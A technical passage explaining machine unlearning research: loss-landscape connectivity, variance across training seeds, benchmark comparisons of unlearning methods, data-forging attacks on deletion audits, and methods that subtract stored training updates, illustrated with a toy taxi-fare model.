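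In the spin-glass model, the weights must climb a barrier to move from one minimum to a lower one, and the barrier's height grows in proportion to Λ. Experiments on real networks in 2018 gave a very different result. Garipov and colleagues searched for curves through weight space that joined trained networks, and Draxler and colleagues separately did the same in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), both groups found curves along which performance hardly got worse. The existence of such a curve is called *mode connectivity*.

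The taxi model shows how extra weights can create a path. With w = u · v, the pairs (1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4) are equally good. Any route between them has to pass through a point where u or v is zero, and there the loss is 7.75. Now add a second pair of weights, so that the model multiplies the distance by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Start with (1, 2.4) in the first pair and (0, 0) in the second, then change the weights as follows:

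1. Raise u₂ to 1. This has no effect on the predictions because v₂ is still zero.
2. Lower v₁ to 0 while raising v₂ to 2.4, so that the sum stays at 2.4.
3. Move u₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect because v₁ is now zero.
4. Lower v₁ to −2.4 while lowering v₂ back to 0. The sum again stays at 2.4.
5. Return u₂ to 0.

The first pair is now (−1, −2.4), and the loss stayed at 0.55 throughout. The second pair compensated while the first changed sign.

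*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with one input. One hidden unit has to handle positive inputs and another negative ones. With exactly two units, the best solutions form two disconnected sets, because the units can't swap roles without raising the loss. With three or more, the best solutions form a single connected set. Weight decay makes this set much smaller but leaves it connected.

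With more inputs, the theoretical results are weaker than the experimental ones. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer of m units, n inputs and certain limits on the weights. For any two networks below a given loss, he defines the barrier as how far above that loss the best path between them has to rise. He proves that the barrier shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n−1)). With 100 inputs, halving this bound would take about 6 × 10²⁹ times as many units. In his experiments, barriers were at most 0.0000166 for 720 pairs of networks with 16 or more units. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or the behavior of gradient descent.

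The optimizer affects which solutions training finds and how they connect. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compare AdamW, the standard optimizer for large networks, with a newer one called Muon. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions that satisfy one optimizer's constraints form a connected set. In a small network they constructed, AdamW and Muon end up in regions separated by a barrier. In experiments with versions of GPT-2, an early language model, they found low-loss curves connecting models trained with the same optimizer and models trained with different ones.

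Nobody in this line of work compared an original model with one retrained without the forget set. But the original model normally has a low loss on the retain set too, so it is reasonable to expect a path between the two models along which that loss stays low. Such a path would mean that unlearning doesn't have to damage the model on the way to the retrained one.

The path would still not be easy to find. If the retain loss is constant along the path, its gradient does not show which way to go or where to stop. In the extreme case Block and colleagues described, that gradient is zero from the start. Researchers find connecting curves by starting with both endpoints, but an unlearning method has only one.

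Gradient descent may also be unable to follow the path. Baturin points to work by Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino on quantities that stay constant when a ReLU network trains with very small steps. In the u · v taxi model, one such quantity is u² − v². If the company deletes trip D and continues training from (1, 2.4), the weights move to about (0.85, 2.34), where the product is 2, as it should be. They can't continue along the valley floor to (1, 2) or (2, 1), because u² − v² would have to change. This doesn't matter in the taxi model, where all these pairs predict the same fares, but in a large network, different points on the valley floor can give different predictions for the forget set.

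### Straight lines and reordered units

Requiring a straight path between two networks is much stricter than allowing a curved one. Two networks are *linearly connected* if the loss stays low at every weighted average of their weights. The taxi pairs (1, 2.4) and (1.2, 2) nearly meet this condition. Their midpoint, (1.1, 2.2), has a product of 2.42 and a loss of 0.5505. The straight line from (1, 2.4) to (−1, −2.4) still passes through (0, 0), where the loss is high, and adding a second pair of weights set to zero doesn't change that.

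In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained a network partway, copied it, and continued training the two copies with different random choices. The resulting networks were linearly connected. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* notes that many researchers take this to mean that the two networks lie in the same *basin*, or valley of the loss surface. In the taxi model, for example, once both runs have settled on positive weights, their later differences are small enough for a straight line between them to stay in the valley.

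This suggests that an original and a retrained model would be much closer if they shared their early training. But for exact unlearning, the shared training can't have used any of the forget set. A forgotten example normally appears in the first epoch, so the two models can share only the starting weights and the few updates made before that example.

Some of the distance between two networks comes only from the order of their units. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, a property called *permutation symmetry*. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, so every minimum has a huge number of copies that compute the same function.

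These copies can be far apart in weight space, and the loss can be high on the straight line between them. In the taxi model with two pairs of weights, suppose one company uses (1, 2.4) and (0, 0), and another uses (0, 0) and (1, 2.4). The two models make identical predictions. Averaging their weights gives (0.5, 1.2) in both pairs, so the averaged model predicts half the correct fare and its loss is 2.35.

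In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independently trained networks are usually linearly connected once their units are reordered to match. The evidence is mixed. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successful matching method, Git Re-Basin, worked only for networks with one type of normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later researchers extended the result to other networks. In 2025, Theus and colleagues achieved it for transformers, the architecture behind language models, but they needed a broader class of symmetries than reordering.

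If the conjecture is right, much of the distance between an original and a retrained model has no effect on predictions, so distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much unlearning remains. The order of the units is also not a problem when the goal is to match a distribution of models. Random starting weights make every order equally likely in both the original and the retrained models. An unlearning method that treats all units alike preserves this, so it never has to reorder them.

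Two models whose units have been matched can still make different predictions on a particular example, even if the straight path between them has low average loss.

### Connecting unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied these ideas directly to unlearning. They ran unlearning methods on language models and classifiers and looked for smooth paths between the results. Because unlearning involves two sets of data, their definition uses two losses. Let φ(t) be the weights at position t on a path from one unlearned model, θ₁, to another, θ₂. The path has no barrier if, for every t between 0 and 1,

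retain loss at φ(t) ≤ (1 − t) · retain loss at θ₁ + t · retain loss at θ₂

forget loss at φ(t) ≥ (1 − t) · forget loss at θ₁ + t · forget loss at θ₂

The retain loss may not rise above the straight line between its values at the two ends, and the forget loss may not fall below the straight line between its own values there.

Under the second condition, a higher forget loss is always acceptable, which conflicts with the goal of matching the retrained model. The retrained taxi model predicts 4 euros for trip D. The true fare was 6 euros, so its loss on that trip is 2. A model that predicted 0 euros would have a loss of 18 and would meet the condition more easily, but an attacker who saw that absurd fare could guess that the company had deleted the trip.

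Cheng and Amiri tried straight lines and quadratic curves. For each curve, they trained a third set of weights that bends the path toward low retain loss and high forget loss. They evaluated 16 models along each path. They measured barriers with benchmark scores on the forget set, such as how much of a forgotten text the model could reproduce. The maximum barrier is the largest rise in a score above its value at the worse endpoint, and the mean barrier is the average rise. The table gives both for language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

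| Model size | Maximum, forgetting 1% of the data | Maximum, 5% | Maximum, 10% | Mean, 1% | Mean, 5% | Mean, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 18.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 9.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Paths become smoother as the model or the forget set grows, but Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning also got worse. A barrier measures only how much worse the models along the path are than the worse endpoint. If both endpoints have failed to forget, the models between them have little room to do worse, and the path looks smooth. A barrier of zero therefore doesn't mean that the unlearning worked.

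The same problem affects their proposal to measure difficulty by smoothness. The maximum barrier was 10.3 on a forget set chosen to be easy and 18.5 on a hard one, so they conclude that smoother paths indicate easier unlearning. But in the table by size, the smoothest paths belong to the cases they describe as more challenging, which contradicts that conclusion.

They also compared training procedures. The maximum barrier was 3.0 when two unlearning runs differed only in their random choices, 8.8 when only one run used a curriculum, which presents the examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one used curvature information. They infer that these changes probably lead to different, disconnected basins. The barriers do show that the procedures matter, but failing to find a smooth quadratic curve doesn't prove that none exists. In their own tests of one method on classifiers, the search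 for a smooth quadratic curve failed even though the straight line, which is a special case of a quadratic curve, was smooth.

#### Privacy inside a smooth basin

The most useful result for unlearning comes from Cheng and Amiri, who connected two language models with a curve. Both models had unlearned a set of news articles using RMU, a method that alters a model's internal representations of the forget set. Models along the curve barely differed in how well they reproduced the forgotten text or answered questions about it, or in their knowledge of the retain set, but their privacy scores ranged from −100 to +100.

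This score compares a membership inference attack on the unlearned model with the same attack on a retrained model. The ideal score is zero, and a large positive or negative score means that the forget set stands out in a way it wouldn't after retraining. So models that were connected by a smooth path and looked almost the same on the usual tests of forgetting differed greatly in what an attacker could learn from them.

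A curve that runs from one extreme to the other should pass close to zero at some point, so a model with a good privacy score may well lie on it. To find that model, a developer would have to compute the score, which requires a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who already had a retrained model wouldn't need to unlearn.

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use a curve to unlearn without needing a retrained model. The curve runs from the original model to a roughly unlearned one. They bend it to keep the retain loss low and the forget loss high, then choose a model on it. When the images to forget are chosen at random, they aim for the accuracy that the original model had on validation images, which it never trained on. This is a more sensible target than the highest possible loss, because a retrained model would not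 have trained on the forgotten images either.

Shi and Wang argue that a whole curve is better than one model because different examples reach their best point at different stages of unlearning. If the best epoch for each of 100 examples were picked independently at random from ten, the chance that all 100 had the same best epoch would be 1 in 10⁹⁹. But the developer can deploy only one model from the curve, and that model will suit some examples better than others. Matching average accuracy also doesn't rule out the kind of privacy differences that Cheng and Amiri found.

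#### The missing comparison with retraining

The unlearned models that Cheng and Amiri connected all came from the same original model, whereas studies of mode connectivity usually connect networks that started from different random weights. Given what Frankle and colleagues found about copies of a partly trained network, smooth paths between two modified copies of a fully trained one are not very surprising. These paths show that the unlearned models are close to each other in terms of the loss, but not whether any of them is close to the retrained model. On the two-valley loss, for example, two Newton steps would both end in the wrong valley, near each other.

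Cheng and Amiri ran one test with retrained models. They drew straight lines between these and models from several unlearning methods, and measured forgetting along each line. Only negative preference optimization (NPO) gave a smooth line. NPO treats the answers in the forget set as rejected answers and trains the model to make them less likely. The other methods showed barriers, even where the models at both ends were about equally useful on other tasks. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most approximate unlearning works through different mechanisms from retraining, based on earlier work that links linear connectivity to shared internal mechanisms.

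The result is a reason not to judge unlearning by final scores alone, but the conclusion about mechanisms goes too far. The test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Retraining on TOFU means fine-tuning the same pretrained language model without the forgotten authors, so the models at both ends of the line share almost all of their training. This makes a straight connection more likely than after retraining from random weights, and NPO's success may not carry over there.

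A barrier is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the barrier between two models retrained with different seeds. If the two barriers were similar, the failure of the other methods would be little evidence about unlearning. Cheng and Amiri don't report that comparison, or one between the original model and the retrained one.

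## Training runs that differ only in their seed

Two training runs with the same data and settings but different seeds usually produce networks that are about equally accurate but disagree on many individual examples. How closely an unlearned model should match a retrained one therefore depends on how much retrained models differ from each other.

### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list five sources of randomness in training:

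- **Starting weights**, which are random numbers.
- **Batch order.** Training shuffles the data before each epoch, which determines when each example comes up and which others share its mini-batch.
- **Augmentation.** Training flips or crops each image at random, so that the network learns from more varied data.
- **Dropout** and similar techniques, which switch off random parts of the network at each step.
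- **Parallel arithmetic.** A graphics processor adds many numbers at once, in an order that can change from run to run.

The order of addition matters because the processor rounds each result. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. In one operation that Summers and Dinneen tested, such rounding differences changed the output by 0.003%. A seed controls everything on the list except the order of addition. Developers can only switch this variation off, which made the software that Summers and Dinneen tested about 15% slower.

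For each source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. Each network had 14 layers, was trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, and classified about 90% of the test images correctly.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
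| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Parallel arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Varying any one of the four sources alone produces nearly as much variation as varying all of them. If their effects added up independently, varying all four would instead give a standard deviation of about 0.47.

For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. In one such pair of runs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both ended near 90%, but they were different networks. Any change to any weight sets off this divergence, which is why the source of the randomness hardly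 matters.

The same one-bit change to a linear classifier, whose loss is convex like the taxi model's, altered no test predictions, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment with 4,000 runs per setting in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and found that the result depends on training length. After 4 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, against 0.45 for varying everything. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. After 128 epochs, two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images when the only change was multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001, and on 5.19% when they had entirely different seeds. Changing only the first mini-batch had a similar effect.

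That last result matters for unlearning because deleting an example changes every mini-batch that contained it. In the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, the forget set is 10% of the training data, so a mini-batch of 256 images contains about 26 images from the forget set. Retraining therefore departs from the original run at the first update. Reusing the seed makes retraining repeatable if the developer also makes the arithmetic deterministic, but we shouldn't expect it to keep the retrained model close to the original.

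### Equally good networks that disagree

Jordan also trained 60,000 networks for 64 epochs each on CIFAR-10, varying only the seed. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was about 0.15 points. Nearly all of this variation was chance in how each network did on the particular 10,000 test images. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set were just 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

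The networks made their mistakes on different images, and whether a network classified one image correctly was nearly independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, the networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

The amount of disagreement is predictable too. Suppose that among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% really are cats, and that the same holds for every other class and percentage. Building on earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, Jordan proves that two runs will then disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single run is wrong. The 14-layer networks fit this well, since a single run was wrong on about 10% of images and two runs disagreed on 10.7%.

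The rule that all seeds are about equally good has exceptions. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, the standard deviation of the estimated true accuracy across seeds was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. An unlearning test may therefore need more seeds if it uses unusual inputs than if it uses ordinary test images.

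### The sensitive first steps

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. They then trained both networks on identical mini-batches with identical augmentation and measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights.

On CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training put a 20-layer network and its copy into different basins. The same change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a disturbance about a tenth the size of the starting weights caused a loss barrier between the two networks. Reordering the copy's units to match the original's did not lower the barriers, so the two networks probably compute different functions. However, a better matching method might still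 find a low-loss path between them. Wider, shallower networks with a slower rise in the learning rate were more stable, but not completely stable.

For the 182-epoch runs in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, 0.5% of training is slightly less than one epoch. If the sensitive period is about that long in those runs too, most training examples first affect the weights during it.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, which Kwok and colleagues found to be orders of magnitude more stable than a randomly initialized one. But more pre-training didn't always improve stability. On two of the five language tasks they tried with BERT, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

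Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when it varied from the start. This seems to contradict the idea of a short sensitive period, but the networks received different random choices for all the remaining epochs rather than one small disturbance. The experiment also measured accuracy, which can vary within a basin, so two models that share early training may end up in the same basin and still make different predictions.

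### Why one retrained model is not enough

None of Jordan's networks trained on the test image that 36.2% of them got right, just as a retrained model has not trained on a forgotten image. If we pick two of these networks at random, there is a 46% chance that only one gets the image right. So if an unlearned model and a retrained model differ on this image, we learn almost nothing about whether the unlearning worked.

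Retraining determines the probability, 36.2%, and successful unlearning has to reproduce it. If a method gave 46% instead, a tester would need about 190 unlearned and 190 retrained models before the gap exceeded two standard errors. Measuring average accuracy over a large forget set takes fewer models, but the average can hide errors on individual images.

### Eighteen methods on ten seeds

Cadet and colleagues tested 18 approximate unlearning methods on five image datasets. They used ResNet18, a standard image network, on all five and TinyViT, a small transformer, on four, for nine pairs of dataset and architecture. For each pair, they trained original and retrained models from ten seeds and applied every method to all ten originals. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images.

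The search for each method's best settings ran for 300 trials and gave higher scores to settings that brought accuracy close to the retrained model's. A developer normally couldn't make that comparison, so the results show the methods under unusually favorable conditions.

The benchmark has two main scores. One adds up the relative differences between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. The other measures how well a membership inference attack can tell forgotten images from test images. Cadet and colleagues grouped the methods into best, average and worst for each pair, and counted a method as failed if it didn't produce a usable model from every seed. Six methods failed at least once:

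| Method | How it works | Failures in nine pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher forgetting | Adds noise to the weights, scaled by the Fisher information | 9 |
| Influence unlearning | Shifts the weights by an influence-function estimate | 6 |
| EU-k | Resets the last k layers and retrains them | 4 |
| CF-k | Continues training only the last k layers | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 1 |
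| SCRUB | Copies the original's outputs on the retain set and moves away from them on the forget set | 1 |

Failures also depended on the architecture. EU-k failed only on ResNet18, while influence unlearning failed on every TinyViT pair.

The most reliable methods all include further training on the retain set. Fine-tuning consists only of this training. Masked Small Gradients first resets the weights that have the smallest gradients when the losses on the retain and forget sets are combined with opposite signs. Convolution Transpose first transposes the weights in the convolutional layers. For accuracy, Fine-tuning and Masked Small Gradients were in the best group on eight of the nine pairs. Against the attack, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose were in the best group on all nine. On ResNet18, these three methods were on average 5 to 11 times faster than retraining.

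A high rank can still hide a poor match with the retrained model, as these results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, show:

| Model | Accuracy on retain set | On forget set | On test set | Attack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 73% |
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Convolution Transpose | 99% | 53% | 53% | 49% |
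| Masked Small Gradients | 91% | 38% | 38% | 50% |

After unlearning with Masked Small Gradients, the attack does no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy on the forget set is 17 points below the retrained model's. The attack does not detect this gap because it compares forgotten images with test images, and the model performs equally badly on both.

Cadet and colleagues also ran a stronger attack, U-LiRA, on the leading methods. It uses many models trained on different splits of the data to learn how models respond to each image after unlearning it, and how they respond if they never trained on it. On CIFAR-10, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose also resisted this attack.

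#### Images that always look like training data

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, the weaker attack flagged the same 10% of the forget set, about 425 of 4,250 images, as training data in all ten retrained models, though none of the models had trained on those images. If the attack had guessed at random each time, we would expect it to flag only about four images in all ten.

These images can't have left a trace in models that never used them. The likely explanation is that the attack relies on the loss, and some images are so easy that every network has a low loss on them. The attack is still no better than chance overall, because it makes the same mistake with easy test images.

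Cadet and colleagues found images that 13 of the 18 methods left detectable for every seed, and describe them as difficult to forget. Some of these images may simply be easy to classify. They also report that the attack flagged 59.6% and 65.2% of the forget set in at least five of ten retrained models, which is close to the 62.3% expected from random guessing.

#### Distance between weights

None of the unlearned ResNet18 models came close to the retrained model's weights, and most stayed closer to the original's. Models at a similar distance from the retrained one performed very differently. Cadet and colleagues conclude that distance may not be a suitable measure of unlearning. The methods also used different amounts of weight decay, which complicates the comparison because weight decay changes the length of the weight vector. Distance depends partly on chance, since even a one-bit change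 at the start of training can lead to very different final weights.

### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Many unlearning methods are random too, so an experiment can repeat the original training, the unlearning, or both. Researchers commonly train one original model and run unlearning on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. They trained ResNet-18 with 75 seeds and ran unlearning on each model with ten further seeds. The forget set was a whole class or subclass of images.

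Suppose a researcher trains I models and unlearns each one J times. The variance of the average score is then

(1/I) · (T + U/J)

where T is the variance that comes from the training seed and U the variance that comes from the unlearning seed. Raising J shrinks only the second term. With a single trained model, the variance can never fall below T, however many times the researcher repeats the unlearning.

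Training usually takes longer than unlearning, so it can still be worth unlearning each model more than once. For a fixed compute budget, Lanyon and colleagues recommend

J = √( (U/T) · (cost of training / cost of unlearning and testing) )

rounded up, with the rest of the budget going to more training seeds. Say training takes 1,000 seconds, unlearning and testing take 200, and T and U are equal. The formula gives 2.24, so J is 3, and ten hours of computing pay for 22 trained models with three unlearning runs each. Spending the same ten hours on one trained model would allow 175 unlearning runs, but the standard deviation of the average would be about four times as large.

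The right split depends heavily on the method. This table shows variances in forget-set accuracy after full-class unlearning and the number of training seeds needed for a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide. The figures are averages over several forgotten classes.

| Method | Variance from training seeds | Variance from unlearning seeds | Training seeds needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
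| SSD, corrected code | 455.2 | 0 | 6,996 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 736 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 45 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

SSD weakens the weights most important to the forget set. It is deterministic, so repeating it on one trained model gives the same result every time and can't show how much results vary across training seeds. Across seeds, its forget-set accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so even 75 seeds would leave a confidence interval almost 10 points wide.

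That figure needs some caution because Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the published SSD code but kept its settings, which may not suit the corrected version. With the original code, the variance from training seeds was only 0.1 for forget-set accuracy, but 120 for retain-set accuracy. Random Labels, which trains on the forget set with random labels, showed the opposite pattern to SSD, with retain-set accuracy depending more on the unlearning seed than on the training seed.

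Repeating the training is also practical for some language-model experiments. Fine-tuning a one-billion-weight model on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, took about ten minutes. However, these repeats vary only the fine-tuning seed, not the pre-training seed.

### Forging a training record

Because many different runs can lead to good models, someone who inspects a model can't easily tell which data produced it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a company could exploit this by leaving its model unchanged and claiming it had deleted the data.

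In the taxi example, trip D covers 2 km for 6 euros, and its gradient at w = 0 is −12. Suppose the company also has a trip E, of 3 km for 4 euros. Its gradient at w = 0 is 3 × (0 − 4), which is also −12. Training on C and E would therefore move w from 0 to 0.65, just as training on C and D does. The company can replace D with E in its records, and anyone who recalculates the step will still get 0.65. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

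The replacement works only at that weight. By w = 0.65, the gradients are −9.4 for D and −6.15 for E, so the company would need a different substitute each time D came up. But it has the complete training record and can search for a substitute at each step. Thudi and colleagues did this for standard networks by sampling many mini-batches without the forgotten example and keeping the one whose update came closest. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because an auditor has to tolerate small differences in arithmetic between computers.

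Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of checkpoints and mini-batches can prove a deletion. They also argue that closeness to retrained weights can't define unlearning, since the unchanged original model might qualify. This second argument is weaker against definitions that compare distributions, such as certified unlearning. A forged log shows that training on the retain set could have produced the original weights with some choice of mini-batches, but certified unlearning also depends on how likely those weights are when retraining draws its mini-batches at random. Thudi and colleagues point out that a company could choose its mini-batches so that the two distributions match, but it would then be using a different training algorithm from the one it declared. Forging is mainly a problem of evidence, because even with a certified method, an auditor has to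 confirm that the company ran it.

#### How hard forging is

The taxi company has to match only one number, but in a network with 11 million weights, the replacement mini-batch has to match 11 million numbers at once. There are about 10⁶⁶⁶ ways to choose 256 images from a retain set of 38,250. Even if each number in the gradient could take only two values, there would be more than 10³˒³⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible gradients. Real gradients aren't spread evenly over these possibilities, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that exact matches are extremely rare.

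In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently at a given checkpoint, and every checkpoint the team sampled met them. Their proof rules out exact forgeries, whereas Thudi and colleagues allow a small error, so the dispute is over how much error an auditor should accept.

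A later paper, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*, compares forging errors with the differences between honest runs of the same computation on several types of hardware. The forging errors were orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor can easily set a tolerance that accepts honest logs and rejects forged ones. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* also finds that existing attacks are easy to detect.

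Forgery is harder to rule out when a company can design its own data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under an assumption about how varied the data are, a randomly sampled example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery, but the proof doesn't cover examples engineered for the purpose. All these defenses also require a training log, because an auditor given only the final weights has no individual steps to recalculate.

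Thudi and colleagues propose using verifiable computation, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this idea with zero-knowledge proofs. These let a company prove, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out a stated computation. Such a proof would show that the company ran the unlearning procedure, but not that the procedure works.

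## One training example followed through later updates

Even with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic, leaving out one example changes every update after its first appearance. Several unlearning methods use a record of training to estimate how far the omission would have moved the final weights. Their accuracy depends largely on whether later updates shrink or enlarge the early difference in weights.

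### How a difference shrinks or grows

Suppose two runs reach the same step with weights w and w + d, and use the same mini-batches from then on. Each run subtracts η times its own gradient, so after one more update they differ by

d − η(∇L(w + d) − ∇L(w))

where L is the loss on that mini-batch. If d is small, the two gradients differ by about Hd, the same straight-line approximation that the Newton step uses. The new difference is therefore approximately

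(I − ηH)d

With a single weight, each update multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. This table follows an initial difference of 1, with η = 0.1:

| Updates later | Curvature 2 | Curvature −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38.3 |

The runs usually come together in a valley, where the curvature is positive, and move apart on a hump, where it is negative. Proofs about noisy fine-tuning also use the fact that runs come together in valleys. But if a valley is too steep for the step size, the runs overshoot and end up further apart. For example, with a step size η of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, each update multiplies the difference between the runs by −1.5. An early difference fades only if the curvature stays between 0 and 2/η, which convexity alone doesn't ensure.

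Growth can't continue at this rate forever, because the approximation fails once the runs are far apart, but it can be fast. A difference of one billionth that grows by 20% per update reaches 1 after 114 updates. Growth of this kind would explain why, in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, a one-bit change produced a different neural network but left a linear classifier's predictions unchanged.

In the taxi model, the rule is exact because the squared loss has constant curvature. In the epoch where C and D came first, trip D raised w by 0.55 in the first update. The average curvature for A and B is 2.5, so the second update multiplied that increase by 0.75, leaving 0.4125. Subtracting 0.4125 from the final w of 1.0375 gives 0.625, the value of w at the end of an epoch without trip D.

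### Subtracting stored updates

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposes a correction that ignores these later effects. During training, the developer records which examples are in each mini-batch and how that mini-batch changes the weights. To make the model forget some examples, the developer subtracts from the weights the recorded changes for every mini-batch that contained any of them.

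Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from retraining, because the later updates would have been different too. In the table, with curvature 2, an update of 1 has an effect of only 0.33 five steps later, so subtracting 1 leaves an error of 0.67, twice the error from doing nothing. With curvature −2, the effect has grown to 2.49, and subtracting 1 removes less than half of it.

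The errors can accumulate because training reuses each example in every epoch. Suppose the taxi company trains for 100 epochs with η fixed at 0.1, always with C and D first. The weight ends at about 2.37. Even late in training, the update from C and D raises w slightly in each epoch, and the update from A and B lowers it again. The 100 saved updates from C and D add up to about 7.07, so subtracting them from the final weight gives −4.70 euros per kilometer, when the right answer is about 2. The loss is convex, so this failure comes entirely from path dependence and from subtracting trip C's contribution along with trip D's.

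This is an extreme case, since trip D is in half of the mini-batches. Graves and colleagues recommend the method for small deletions. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed up to 1% of the mini-batches. It fell quickly when they removed more, but a little further training restored it.

That limit is easy to exceed. In the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, an epoch has about 166 mini-batches, so one image affects 0.6% of them, but images from their forget set would appear in practically every mini-batch. Subtracting all those updates would return the network to its random starting weights. Larger mini-batches make the problem worse, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also reports.

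The privacy results look better. Graves and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 for ten epochs and ran a membership inference attack on a set of individual images. The attack classified 97.5% of them as training data before the subtraction and none afterwards. Without the subtraction, continued training on the retain set took three epochs to bring that rate to zero.

But zero isn't necessarily the right target, since such attacks also flag some images that a model wasn't trained on. Graves and colleagues' "naive retraining" baseline continues training from the original weights, so it doesn't show how many images the attack would flag after training from scratch. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes the method as imperfect and without guarantees.

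### Expanding the whole run

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, a separate paper from the one on forging, write the final weights in terms of the starting weights:

wₜ ≈ w₀ − η · (sum of all mini-batch gradients at w₀) + (curvature terms)

The first sum doesn't depend on the order of the data, because its gradients are all evaluated at the same point. The curvature terms, which correct for the movement of the weights during training, do depend on the order.

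Removing an example from the first sum takes only one gradient calculation. If training lasts m epochs with mini-batches of size b, the developer computes the example's gradient at w₀, multiplies it by ηm/b and adds the result to the final weights. Thudi and colleagues call this *single-gradient unlearning*. Removing the example from even the largest curvature terms takes a separate calculation for almost every training step. With mini-batches of one example, this takes at least as much computation as training, so their method leaves those terms unchanged.

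The method is reasonable for one epoch of the taxi model. Trip D's gradient at w = 0 is −12, so the method lowers w by 0.6, from 1.0375 to 0.4375. Retraining gives 0.5875 if the company leaves trip D's place in the mini-batch empty and still divides by two. The earlier figure of 0.625 came from dividing by one. The method therefore reduces the error, measured as the distance from the retrained w, from 0.45 to 0.15. After 100 epochs, however, it would subtract 60 from w, because it treats trip D's gradient as if it had stayed at −12.

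#### Training that makes unlearning easier

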